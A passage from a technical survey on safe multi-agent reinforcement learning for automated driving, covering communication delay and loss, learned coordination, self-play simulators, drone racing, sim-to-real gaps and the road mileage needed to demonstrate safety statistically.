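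IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), defines a minimum set of such assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users in particular scenarios, according to the working group's page, *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. IEEE lists a 2025 amendment. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, describes how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops and test the choice (IEEE (2024)). The working group states that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Two makers could follow it and arrive at different values, so the example above would still need a regulator or an agreement between the makers.

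Common numbers do not always settle who goes first. At a narrow gap between parked vans, two oncoming cars may have equal priority, and separately trained fleets can settle on opposite conventions (see the discussion of equilibrium selection). A supervisor like the one for merging could make such conflicts worse. If maker A's supervisor gives priority to merging cars and maker B's gives it to cars on the main road, each may fix its own car's plan first and expect the other car to adapt.

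Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination are names for cooperation between agents that did not train together. A common idea is to train each policy with many different partners so that it doesn't depend on one convention. This alone may not be enough, as the crossing shows. With the earlier rewards (1 if exactly one car goes, 0 if both wait and −100 for a crash), suppose that 99% of unfamiliar partners wait and 1% go. A car that goes then earns −0.01 on average, and a car that waits earns 0.01. A well-trained car therefore waits, even though almost every partner would have let it through. If both makers train their cars this way, their cars will both wait when they meet.

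A shared priority rule would break the tie, and so would the informal conventions of human drivers. The 2025 paper on causal responsibility describes one way to learn these conventions, responsibility-aware control barrier functions, which use data to model which road user should depart further from its preferred path in a given situation. Two makers whose systems learned from the same human traffic might arrive at similar conventions without sharing their policies. The systems would also learn the ambiguities of human driving, including local differences in who usually gives way.

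## Limited sensing and imperfect communication

Two cars that follow the same priority rule can still collide if each is wrong about the other's position. When the northbound car at the crossing decides whether to go, it has almost current data on its own position and speed. For everything else, it relies on what its sensors can detect and on radio messages from other vehicles, and some of that information is missing or old.

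### What the sensors can't reach

Cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, need a clear line of sight. Suppose a parked van hides a cyclist until the northbound car is 10 m from her path. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 19 m to stop. To stop within 10 m, it would have to approach every such van at no more than 35 km/h, whether or not a cyclist is behind it.

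Radio can fill some of these gaps. *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) points out that vehicle-to-vehicle messages still get through when something blocks the view. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Smith, Ahmad and colleagues have cars share the obstacles and lane boundaries they detect, so a car on the far side of the van could report the cyclist.

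If no other car can see a cyclist, none will report her, so a car can't take silence from the others as evidence that the road is clear. It needs a positive report that a particular area is empty, and that report soon goes out of date. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s can be 2.5 m inside an area that was empty half a second ago.

### How old a message is

The age of the data is the time the message took to arrive plus the time since then. According to *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the SAE J2735 standard has each vehicle broadcast a basic safety message ten times a second. If each message takes 100 ms to arrive, its data are 100 ms old on arrival and almost 200 ms old just before the next message arrives.

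At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.39 m in 100 ms, so the gap between two cars approaching head-on at that speed shrinks by 2.78 m. Each car knows its own current position, so if it treats a 100 ms old message from the other car as current, it overestimates the gap by 1.39 m. A roadside computer that receives both positions 100 ms late overestimates the gap by 2.78 m. The proof for the BH-CBF filter assumes communication without delay, but a car at this speed covers the filter's 10 cm clearance in about 7 ms.

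If the message carries a time stamp, the receiver can correct for much of this by moving its estimate of the other car's position forward at the reported speed. As long as that car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and accelerates at no more than 3 m/s², the estimate after 100 ms is within 3 cm of its true position. But a safety filter also has to predict where the other car could stop. If the car ahead brakes fully just after sending its message, it will stop 1.39 m short of the point its follower calculates, because the follower assumes that the braking starts 100 ms later. Using the uncorrected position would be safer in this case, but more dangerous when the other car is approaching from the side. The filter therefore has to allow for a range of positions and speeds.

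Message delay depends on the network. *Safe Human-Inspired Mesoscopic Hybrid Automaton for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) gives 100 ms as the conventional upper limit for road-safety applications. It also cites simulations with delays below 20 ms at rates under 1,000 messages per second. If that rate counts all senders on the channel, 100 cars sending ten messages a second each would reach it. Smith and colleagues measured 10–20 ms between their model cars, but put production V2X networks at 50–200 ms because of congestion, handoffs and security processing. None of these figures is the guaranteed maximum that a proof needs.

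### A margin for delay and what it costs

If the longest possible message delay is known, the designer can increase the minimum gap between vehicles by the distance it could shrink in that time. In an example from *CIPS* (2026), two vehicles in a platoon must stay at least 3 m apart. The gap can close at up to 8.5 m/s and a message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, so the gap can shrink by up to 0.85 m in that time. The sender therefore has to transmit before the gap falls to 3.85 m.

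Such margins reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars 4.6 m long follow one another at 50 km/h with gaps of half a second, one lane carries about 4,300 cars an hour. *Managing connected and automated vehicles with flexible routing at "lane-allocation-free" intersections* (2020) describes half a second as the smallest safety gap for fully connected and automated traffic. Adding 1.39 m to each gap for a delay of 100 ms reduces the flow to about 3,900 cars an hour, and a margin for 200 ms reduces it to about 3,500. In the same paper's simulations of junctions without signals, longer safety gaps also made vehicles wait longer. *Analyzing Traffic Delay at Unmanaged Intersections* (2018) identifies the gap between successive vehicles and the order in which they pass as strong influences on waiting time.

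The margin can be much smaller if the vehicles are predictable. Liu, Nicolai-Scanio and colleagues (2020), in *Latency-Robust Control of High-Speed Signal-Free Intersections*, consider a roadside unit that receives each car's position after a delay $\theta$ and sends back a target speed, which takes another $\theta$ to arrive. Each car keeps to its target speed within an error $\epsilon$. Since the unit chose the earlier targets itself, it can calculate how far each car has travelled, apart from that error. If it sends new targets at intervals of $\delta$, the range of possible positions has length

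$$\Delta = 2\epsilon(\theta+\delta).$$

With a speed error of 0.5 m/s and one decision per second, this range is 1 m without delay and 1.1 m with a delay of 100 ms. Liu and colleagues' estimate assumes that the delay is much shorter than the interval between decisions. The range is also this small only if cars follow their target speeds closely. If a human driver's speed could differ from the target by 3 m/s, the range would be 6.6 m with the same delay. Liu and colleagues also prove that a safe target speed exists at a given step exactly when the following car would keep its distance by braking as hard as it can.

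Delay also arises inside the car, between a command and the resulting acceleration. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway*, study its effect on a platoon in which spacing errors must not grow from one car to the next. If this delay is at most $\tau_0$, cars that use only their own sensors can meet this requirement with any headway (following time) above $2\tau_0$. If each car also receives the acceleration of the car ahead and responds to it with strength $k_a$, between 0 and 1, the threshold falls to $2\tau_0/(1+k_a)$. With $\tau_0=0.5$ s and $k_a=0.5$, communication lowers the threshold from 1 s to 0.67 s, which at 25 m/s shortens the following distance from 25 m to about 17 m. However, the calculation assumes that messages arrive instantly, and it concerns the stability of the platoon rather than collisions. The theorem shows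 that headways above the threshold are sufficient, but not that they are necessary, although Ma and colleagues call the threshold a minimum.

A filter can compensate for a known delay by predicting the state the system will be in when its command takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) used this method in a cruise-control simulation and recovered the delay-free behaviour. A more cautious version that intervened earlier kept the car within its limits even when it was set for only half the true delay.

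### When a message never arrives

A safety margin for delayed messages, however large, doesn't protect against lost ones. Suppose the northbound car broadcasts that it is about to go, and then goes. If the message doesn't reach the eastbound car, both may go. Requiring an acknowledgement doesn't solve the problem, because the acknowledgement can get lost too, and so can the reply to it. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

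An eastbound car and a northbound car approaching the same intersection can avoid a collision if they use messages only to give each other permission to go. The eastbound car promises to wait, and then waits whether or not the promise arrives. The northbound car goes only if it has received the promise. If the message is lost, both cars wait, which causes a delay but not a collision.

The same reasoning seems to extend to BH-CBF, although Xu and colleagues assume reliable communication. Within the model, a car that braked fully whenever a neighbour's message was missing would keep the guarantee, because it can brake without any messages and the other cars already allow for its braking. But it would brake very often on the crowded roundabout, where the busiest car had at least nine neighbours. If each message had an independent 1% chance of being lost, at least one of nine would be missing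 in 8.6% of steps, and the car would brake fully about once every 1.2 seconds. At a loss rate of 10%, it would brake in 61% of steps. The car would also have to know which vehicles should be sending it messages, and it would not know to expect one from a vehicle that had just arrived and whose first message was lost.

Another option is to accept a probabilistic guarantee. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) builds delay and random data loss into a barrier condition and derives a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe. This theory is still new. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) notes that earlier work on safety controllers had not covered delay and loss together for random systems with polynomial dynamics, a broad class of nonlinear models. A probability bound depends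 on how the losses occur. A lorry between two cars can block many messages in a row, which is extremely unlikely under a model with independent losses.

### Cars that announce their intentions

Designers can also let the cars learn what to send. In Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026), *IntNet*, each car sends two kinds of message at every step. The first contains a compressed version of the car's observations and its action probabilities from the previous step. The car then predicts its next two observations, calculates its action probabilities for each, and sends these as a second message describing its intentions. A learned scheduler decides which cars exchange messages, and another network weighs the messages each car receives.

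Parada and colleagues tested IntNet in a modified highway-env with a radio range of 60 m. In the merging task, which had three learning cars and two simulated human drivers, all the learning cars arrived in 93.2% of episodes, compared with 66.1% for the best competing method and 10.3% without communication. In a second test, the researchers varied the number of cars at an intersection and compared IntNet with IC3Net, an earlier method in which agents learn when to communicate but don't share intentions.

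| Learning cars | Episodes with a collision: IntNet | IC3Net |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 12.3% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 15.4% |

With the scheduler, the cars used 41% of the possible links on average, and the success rate was 88.2%, compared with 86.3% when all cars within range communicated. The difference is well within the variation between runs, so the scheduler apparently saved bandwidth without lowering the success rate. However, the radio channel still has to carry the peak load, which can't be determined from the average.

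Cars send intention messages because no sensor can measure what another car is about to do. But an announced intention is a forecast, and the sender may act differently. Each car also chooses its action after receiving the others' intentions. Two cars could both announce that they will probably go and then both wait, or both announce that they will wait and then both go. Training makes such failures rarer, but nothing rules them out. Parada and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of learning provides no inherent safety guarantee, and leave communication delays and lost packets to future work.

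### Four numbers for a whole junction

*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026) replaces messages between cars with a broadcast from a central program, the Master. The Master receives every vehicle's position and velocity and sends the same four numbers to all the cars. These numbers have no predefined meaning, and the Master and the cars learn to use them during training. Once a second, each car combines them with its own position and velocity and either raises or lowers its target speed by 5 m/s. The cars receive no other information about one another.

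The tests in highway-env used 72 intersection layouts, made by rotating 18 basic ones. Each episode had three learning cars and two that drove at a constant 20 m/s. After 900 training episodes, the learning cars had no collisions in 100 test episodes, compared with 31 and 35 for two other learning methods. They crossed in 7.8 steps on average, compared with 12.7 for the faster of the other two methods. When all five cars used the trained policy without further training, six of 100 episodes ended in a collision.

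The test layouts came from the same set as the training layouts, all results come from one random seed, and zero collisions in 100 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%. The experiment still shows that a very small signal can coordinate several cars. If each number takes four bytes, the broadcast uses only 16 bytes per second. Its size doesn't grow with the number of cars, but the Master's input does, because the Master needs four numbers from or about each vehicle.

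The system depends on that broadcast. When Lifshits and colleagues replaced its four numbers with zeros, the average reward fell from 56.6 to −304.7, where the penalty for a collision is 300. With random numbers, it fell only to 25.7. The drop with zeros may therefore be due less to the loss of useful information than to an input the cars had rarely met in training. Whatever the cause, a car that filled in zeros for a lost message would be dangerous. The simulator also had no sensor delay. At 20 m/s, a car travels 20 m between decisions, and anything the Master fails to detect is invisible to every car.

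### Training with delayed messages

A policy can learn to handle delayed information if it is trained with delays. Smith and colleagues trained cars in CARLA with fixed delays of one, two or five steps, or with delays that varied between zero and five steps. A barrier-function filter checked each command, using larger margins when data was late, and the car made an emergency stop if no safe action existed.

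In 50 simulated test episodes with a delay of two steps, the full system, which combines delay training with a safety filter, had two collisions. A version with the filter but no delay training had 15, and a version with delay training but no filter had 42. The full system had no collisions when the delay varied. Communication reduced the share of actions that the filter had to change from 18.7% to 11.4%. Both parts of the method help, but the two collisions conflict with the claim that the filter formally guarantees safety. One possible cause is that the filter looks only one step ahead, like the filters that failed in the BH-CBF tests, so an emergency stop may come too late. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, as on the team's hardware, the two-step delay was 200 ms, which is within the range that Smith and colleagues give for production networks.

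They then ran the policies on one-tenth-scale cars that exchanged data over Wi-Fi. The cars that used the filter and policies trained with delays had no collisions on either of two small tracks, with up to two obstacles. Messages took only 10–20 ms to arrive, but the cars sent them five times a second, so the data could be more than 200 ms old just before the next message came.

Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Decoupled Delay Compensation*, leave the trained policy unchanged and add a program that estimates the current state from late measurements. This made policies more robust to delay and loss, especially in tasks that need close coordination. However, a filter's margin requires a bound on the estimation error, which a best estimate does not provide. *DCT-MARL* (2025) trains platoons on delayed observations and relies on a penalty to keep gaps above a safe distance.

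Data errors can be harder to notice than delays. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that small observation errors in a few agents can raise safety costs while task reward stays normal.

### Cars without a radio

All these methods assume that the vehicles involved can exchange messages. Smith and colleagues note that the US Department of Transportation has a national strategy for deploying V2X to reduce traffic deaths. But the strategy does not ensure that every car will have a working radio, and partial deployment helps less than one might expect. If half of all cars have compatible radios and cars meet at random, both cars will have one in only a quarter of encounters. Even if 90% of cars have one, all 16 vehicles on a roundabout like the one in the BH-CBF tests would be connected only about 19% of the time. Otherwise, the connected cars would have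 to leave wider gaps around at least one vehicle, as they would for a human driver.

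## How far experiments have moved from grid worlds towards roads

Safe MARL research has moved beyond grid worlds, and researchers have tested learning agents on maps of real roads, on model cars and on racing drones. Shields that rely on a finite model have barely left grid worlds, because the number of states grows so fast with each extra agent. The strongest guarantees come from simulations, and the policies that ran on hardware mostly had no proven guarantees.

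The largest simulations use self-play, in which agents learn by interacting with copies of themselves. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) trained simulated drivers this way. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) used a form of self-play to race real drones. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran trained policies on model cars. The table compares these studies with the most realistic tests of cost limits, shields and filters.

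| Method | Study | Most realistic domain | Agents | Guarantee | Hardware in that study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | Teng and colleagues | Simulated motorway merge | 4–5 learning cars, 4–5 simulated human drivers | Limit on expected cost, if the estimates are good enough | No |
| Shield | Brorholt and colleagues | Simulated single-lane platoon | 9 learning cars and a front car | Hard, within a finite model | No |
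| Safety filter | Xu and colleagues | Simulation on maps of a real roundabout and junction | 12–16, up to 50 in timing tests | Hard, within an exact vehicle model | No |
| Self-play | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Simulated towns and recorded street scenes | Up to 150 in training | None | No |
| Self-play | Geles and colleagues | Drone racetrack | 4 | None | Yes |
| Collision penalty | Beerwerth and colleagues | Model road network at 1:18 scale | 3 | None | Yes |

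Of the methods that come with a proof, filters have been tested in the conditions closest to real roads. Those tests use real road maps, but the dynamics are still known and the information perfect, as in a grid world. Other filters have run on six small drones and on one-tenth-scale cars, but nobody had verified the drones' learned barrier, and the cars' filter had allowed two collisions in simulation.

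### What the simulators model and leave out

Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which divides the joints of a simulated robot among several agents. It simulates forces and contact with the ground, so its physics is far richer than a grid world's. But the agents control parts of one body, so the experiments don't test right of way or coordination between vehicles from different manufacturers.

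In highway-env, the agents are cars on roads with lanes, and simple rules usually control the other cars. The simulator moves vehicles with basic equations of motion and has no tyre slip, weather or realistic sensors. It is better suited to experiments on which car should go first than to experiments on whether a car can stop in time.

MetaDrive adds more detailed vehicle physics and can generate an almost unlimited variety of roads and traffic. In their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues explain that its images are less detailed so that it can run faster. CARLA has realistic lighting, weather, pedestrians and sensor noise, but it is too slow for the largest training runs.

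The model-car benchmark uses SigmaRL, a training framework for connected cars. SigmaRL assumes that every car's state and a detailed map are available, and its simulated cars carry out commands without delay or noise.

Waymax starts from traffic scenes that Waymo's vehicles recorded. In the usual test, one policy drives one car, while the other cars follow their recorded paths and adjust their speed according to the intelligent driver model. They can brake for the test car but can't steer around it. Each scene lasts only seconds and covers less than 100 m. GPUDrive also uses recorded Waymo scenes, but runs many at once on a graphics processor so that several learning agents can train together. Both use real road layouts, but the recorded people can't react to a different driver as they would have in reality.

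### 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

Apple's simulator, GIGAFLOW, randomly stretches, skews and flips eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road. It runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 agents. A single neural network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian.

Agents earn rewards for reaching their goals and lose reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh driving. The weights on these terms vary randomly between agents, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The same network controls every agent, but when choosing one agent's actions it receives only that agent's reward weights, not the others'. It must therefore learn to drive among cars with unknown priorities.

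Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The run cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km. Most of the driving was uneventful, so the algorithm discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those the network could learn most from. This helps the network learn more from rare events, but only if they occur in the simulator. Many of the harder skills, such as merging across several lanes, became reliable only after 90 million km or more.

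Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on CARLA, Waymax and nuPlan, another benchmark that uses recorded traffic. Without further training, it beat the best earlier system on each, although each of those systems had been designed or trained for its benchmark. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed all of them and judged that the policy could have avoided only five, all in Waymax. In most of the other Waymax collisions, a simulated driver swerved into the car or the scene began with two road users already overlapping. The researchers were judging their own system, but they published videos that others can check.

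In the best-known result, the policy drove more than 3 million simulated km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. The paper compares this with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and 24,800 km per crash in a study of San Francisco. But for the simulated test, the researchers reduced the random errors in vehicle movement, let the agents make decisions more often and set every driver to prioritise safety. The result therefore measures how well cautious copies of one policy avoid incidents with each other, while the human figures include crashes involving drunk drivers, icy roads and worn tyres.

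Each Waymax scene is shorter than 100 m, so all 44,097 scenes cover less than 4,410 km. There was at least one collision every 24 km, or one every 880 km counting only the five avoidable ones. Neither figure is a crash rate for real roads, because the benchmark itself caused many of the collisions. The contrast with 3 million km shows that a distance between incidents means little without a description of the other drivers.

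### Coordination without traffic law

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their two networks were about a tenth of the size of Apple's. The Transformer, which was the better of the two on most measures, trained on 57 years of driving. It scored 29 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for Apple's policy. This is not a fair test of GIGAFLOW's results because the Transformer had so much less training, and the researchers did not set out to match GIGAFLOW's scores. Collisions in CARLA were about as rare as with Apple's policy, and the low scores came largely from breaking traffic rules and failing to complete routes.

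One of their tests closely resembles the crossing. In 63 scenes, a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of scenes the car on the main road let the other go first. Hiding the line from both cars changed the order in only one scene.

The cars coordinated perfectly by following a convention that differs from traffic law. This worked because both cars used the same policy. A human driver on the main road would have expected the side-road car to wait, but it might have pulled out in front of her.

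This is partly because the cars had no incentive to give way. The researchers did not penalise crossing the line, because a driver needs to stop there only when someone else is coming. They also can't easily reward a car for giving way, because they have not found a general way to calculate whether it has done so.

The simulator represented a red light as a line across the incoming lane and penalised cars for crossing it, so some cars also avoided this penalty by driving round the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the researchers' simulator did not.

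Their training records also show that one careful driver can do little alone to prevent collisions. Each car had a random weight between 0 and 1 on avoiding collisions. About 19% of random pairs include at least one car with a weight below 0.1, but such cars were involved in 49% of collisions. The other car's weight made little difference.

### Teaching cars to count each other's rewards

GIGAFLOW's agents each pursue their own reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, also train each car to improve the average reward of all the cars around it. During training, one critic estimates the car's own future reward, $Q^I$, and another estimates the average for all cars, $Q^G$. The policy chooses its action $a_i$ to maximise

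$$Q^I(o_i,a_i)+\Big[Q^G(o_i,a_i,s,a_{-i})-V(o_i,s,a_{-i})\Big],$$

where $o_i$ is the car's observation, $s$ contains the states of all the cars and $a_{-i}$ contains the other cars' actions. $V$ estimates the average reward without knowing $a_i$, so the bracket should measure what this car's action contributes.

This is an attempt to assign credit and blame. But $V$ doesn't depend on the action that the policy is adjusting, so subtracting it doesn't change the direction of the published update. If $V$ helps, it must do so indirectly, for example through parts of the network it shares with $Q^G$. The critic's design seems to matter more. The critic models how the cars in each pair affect each other and then how all the cars interact. Removing these two parts raised the collision rate at an intersection from 3.94% to 22.74%.

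The tests used the MetaDrive simulator, and each car sensed its surroundings with a simple lidar that had a range of 50 m. At an intersection without signals, which started with 30 cars, 88.8% of cars reached their destination and 3.94% collided, compared with 16.35% for the safest of the six competing methods. On a roundabout with 40 cars, 90.7% arrived and 3.22% collided, compared with 10.52% for the safest competitor. The researchers trained each method eight times and tested it in 160 episodes, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

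However, a collision rate of 3.94% means about one trip in 25 ends in a crash. Someone who crossed ten such intersections a day would crash every two or three days. The rewards help to explain this high rate. A car gains 10 points for arriving and loses 5 for crashing, so on those numbers alone, going is better than waiting forever unless at least two trips in three end in a crash.

Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated COIN with eight small robots at a model intersection. The other vehicles existed only in simulation. The robots followed waypoints derived from the trained policy's commands, and a motion-capture system tracked them. Their wheels let them move in any direction, which a car can't do. The paper gives no collision count for the robots. The demonstration shows that real machines can follow the planned paths, but gives little evidence of how the policy would handle skidding, slow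 brakes or poor sensors.

### What drone racing shows about roads

Geles and colleagues gave learned policies a much harder physical test. Up to four 220 g drones raced three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, at speeds of up to 22 m/s (79 km/h). The drones had learned entirely in a simulation that modelled the disturbed air beneath nearby drones.

The training method is designed to stop a policy from relying on particular partners. In ordinary joint training, four drones learned to take different routes and almost never collided with one another. But when the researchers raced each policy against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. The coordination worked only with the partners from training, as with cars from two manufacturers that had learned opposite priority rules.

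In the new method, called league-play, a drone races against earlier versions of itself 75% of the time. The rest of the time, its opponents come from a fixed group of 20 other policies, including four that ignore other drones. In simulated races with one to eight drones, the average crash rate was 23.3%, compared with 78.0% for policies trained alone. The paper's claim to have cut collisions by more than 50% comes from these simulations, not the real races.

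On the real track, drones racing in groups of four completed an average of 90.9% of the course. The 12 flights in these races together missed more than one full race distance, so at least two must have ended early, which is at least one crash for every 1.2 km flown.

The drones also raced a five-time Swiss champion. With three drones in the air, they completed 91.7% of the course on average and he completed 58.3%. But he flew only nine races against them, and he was usually behind and took more risks as he tried to catch up. In one of the five one-on-one races, his drone and its opponent touched in mid-air.

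These results are good evidence that learned coordination can still work on fast, real machines, and that varied training partners help. They are much weaker evidence about road safety. Everyone on a racetrack knows the course, travels in the same direction and accepts the risk of a crash. Nobody has right of way, and no child can run onto the course. Each drone also received the position and speed of every other drone from a motion-capture system, which no public road has.

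Geles and colleagues conclude that robots should be made safe around others through the demands of multi-agent interaction rather than isolated safety constraints. Their experiments don't test this, because none of the methods they compared used a safety filter. Engineers could also use both approaches by running a filter on top of a policy trained by league play.

### From a simulator to model cars

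Beerwerth and colleagues measured how a driving policy's performance changes as its surroundings become more realistic. They trained policies with SigmaRL, using four cars at one intersection. They then tested the policies, without further training, with three cars on a larger map that also had a ring road and slip roads.

The experiments used the same map in three settings. The first was a simulation that moved each car exactly as the policy commanded. The second was a digital twin, a more detailed simulation that used a vehicle model fitted to recordings of the real cars and included sensor and control errors. The third was a laboratory with cars 22 cm long. In the digital twin and the laboratory, a controller turned the policy's commands into a smooth path for each car.

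| Setting | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Distance outside the lane per 100 m | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.37 | 46 m | 0.76 m/s |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 39 m | 0.77 m/s |
| Model cars | 4.49 | 41 m | 0.73 m/s |

The collision rate was about twelve times as high on the model cars as in the simulation. With distances scaled up by 18, the model cars collided about every 400 m. In early trials with five cars, they collided so often that people had to keep stepping in, so the main tests used three.

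The exact ratio is uncertain. Each setting had 27 runs of 18 seconds, or roughly 1.1 km of driving in total, so the rate for the simulation comes from about four collisions. Results on the model cars also varied greatly between runs. The increase from the digital twin to the laboratory is the clearest measure of what the simulators did not reproduce, because the same controller ran in both. The change from the simulation to the digital twin reflects both more realistic vehicles and a different control system.

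In every setting, including before the laboratory tests, the cars spent about two-fifths of the distance or more partly outside their lanes, although the lanes were narrow. Training penalised collisions and leaving the lane, but no filter was used to prevent either. The experiment therefore shows how a policy can deteriorate on hardware, but not whether a filter such as BH-CBF would have prevented the collisions. Jianye Xu and Bassam Alrifaee worked on both BH-CBF and this benchmark, so testing the filter on these cars would be a natural next step. The filter would have to cope with motor delays and camera positioning errors, both of which its proof excludes.

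### Why policies fail outside their simulator

A small error in the vehicle model can quickly take a car off its predicted path. If a car on a bend with a radius of 50 m turns 10% more sharply than its model predicts, it will be about 40 cm from the predicted path after 20 m unless it corrects its steering. A policy trained without such errors may correct too much or too little.

A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator so that the real vehicle is more likely to resemble a version the policy was trained on. Sisask and colleagues varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without giving the policy these variations as input. Before they did this, their policies could not make meaningful progress in CARLA, even though CARLA is also a simulator. Randomisation makes a policy more robust, but it doesn't establish the largest error a safety filter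 must allow for.

Many simulated drivers receive information that a real car lacks. According to *Pictura* (2026), agents in large-scale self-play act on a complete description of the scene, which few if any on-board sensors can supply. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons why policies from simulators often fail on real vehicles. The other is that their commands suit only the simulated car's dynamics. Newer methods try to close the gap. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), for example, trains agents directly on simulated camera views, but producing images takes far more computing per simulated kilometre than listing the positions of cars.

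Simulated drivers that replay recordings or follow simple rules don't respond to a car as people would. In the simulator behind *TerraTransfer* (2026), only the vehicles learn, and pedestrians and cyclists are part of the environment. Self-play lets all the agents respond to one another, but they may develop habits that no person has, such as stopping on a main road to give way to traffic from a side road. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may be unable to coordinate safely with people, and adds a reward for behaviour to which a model of human driving assigns a high probability. This should make a car more predictable, although it may also pass on bad human habits.

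A policy can fail on a new road even if the vehicles and sensors stay the same. The unfiltered policies in the BH-CBF study crashed far more often on the second map, and the Tartu policies sometimes stopped halfway round tight bends in CARLA. GIGAFLOW's policy did much better on unfamiliar roads, perhaps because its training maps kept changing shape and it had driven much further in training. But each of its tests on real road layouts lasted only seconds, too short to reveal many of the problems a car might meet on a long journey.

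### Why researchers still use small domains

In a small domain, researchers can work out the right answer exactly. Alatur and colleagues proved with only one state and two agents that, in some games, no size of penalty for harm leads to the best safe behaviour. If a penalty method had failed in a city simulator with 150 cars, nobody could have told whether the method was at fault or needed more training. A small model also lets designers check every state for unsafe actions, including states that random tests would almost never reach.

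Another reason experiments stay in simulation is the number of training runs they need. Zhang and colleagues compared seven methods in three traffic scenarios and trained each method eight times per scenario, for a total of 168 runs before any further experiments. Nobody could do that with real cars, and even with model cars, someone has to put the vehicles back after each collision.

Small, shared test problems also make results easier to compare, because a grid world with a few lines of rules is easier to describe unambiguously. When Sisask and colleagues tried to follow GIGAFLOW's method, they found conflicting statements in the paper about how it rewarded driving at stop lines.

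Larger benchmarks can define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score has no penalty for running red lights and strongly rewards progress. A policy could therefore improve its nuPlan score by running red lights.

Tests in small domains can expose a bad method, but passing them shows only that a method works in the easiest case. If a method can't get two cars with perfect information to agree on who goes first, it won't do so when rain and a cyclist are added.

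## What evidence public roads demand and what driverless fleets have shown

A simulator tests a policy only against the traffic programmed into it, so a developer needs evidence from real roads to show that the policy kills fewer people than human drivers do. Deaths are so rare per mile driven that this evidence takes a very long time to collect.

### How far a car must drive without a death

Suppose a car has the same small probability $\lambda$ of a fatal failure in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a failure is

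$$(1-\lambda)^n\approx e^{-\lambda n}.$$

The 95% upper bound on $\lambda$ is the value at which such a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting $e^{-\lambda n}=0.05$ gives $\lambda=\ln 20/n$, or about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

BH-CBF vehicles drove 115 km without a collision on the replayed roundabout. From that distance, the rule gives an upper bound on the collision rate of one every 38 km, even if the simulation copied the real roundabout perfectly. Evidence for a much lower rate has to come from the proof and from tests of its assumptions.

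The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that there were 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026 (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). A fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. The rate for all of 2025 was 1.10 (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, 2026), and showing the same against that rate would take 273 million miles.

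The required mileage has hardly changed in a decade. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated a requirement of 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before they released the cars to the public. Fleets have since grown, and at the same pace the 3,871 cars Waymo recalled in June 2026 would cover 294 million miles in about four months. But a fleet of that size is already carrying passengers, so the test involves the public.

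A single death raises the requirement sharply:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.02 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 465 million |
| 2 | 617 million |
| 3 | 760 million |

Fleets that are safer than human drivers can also fail the test of driving 294 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

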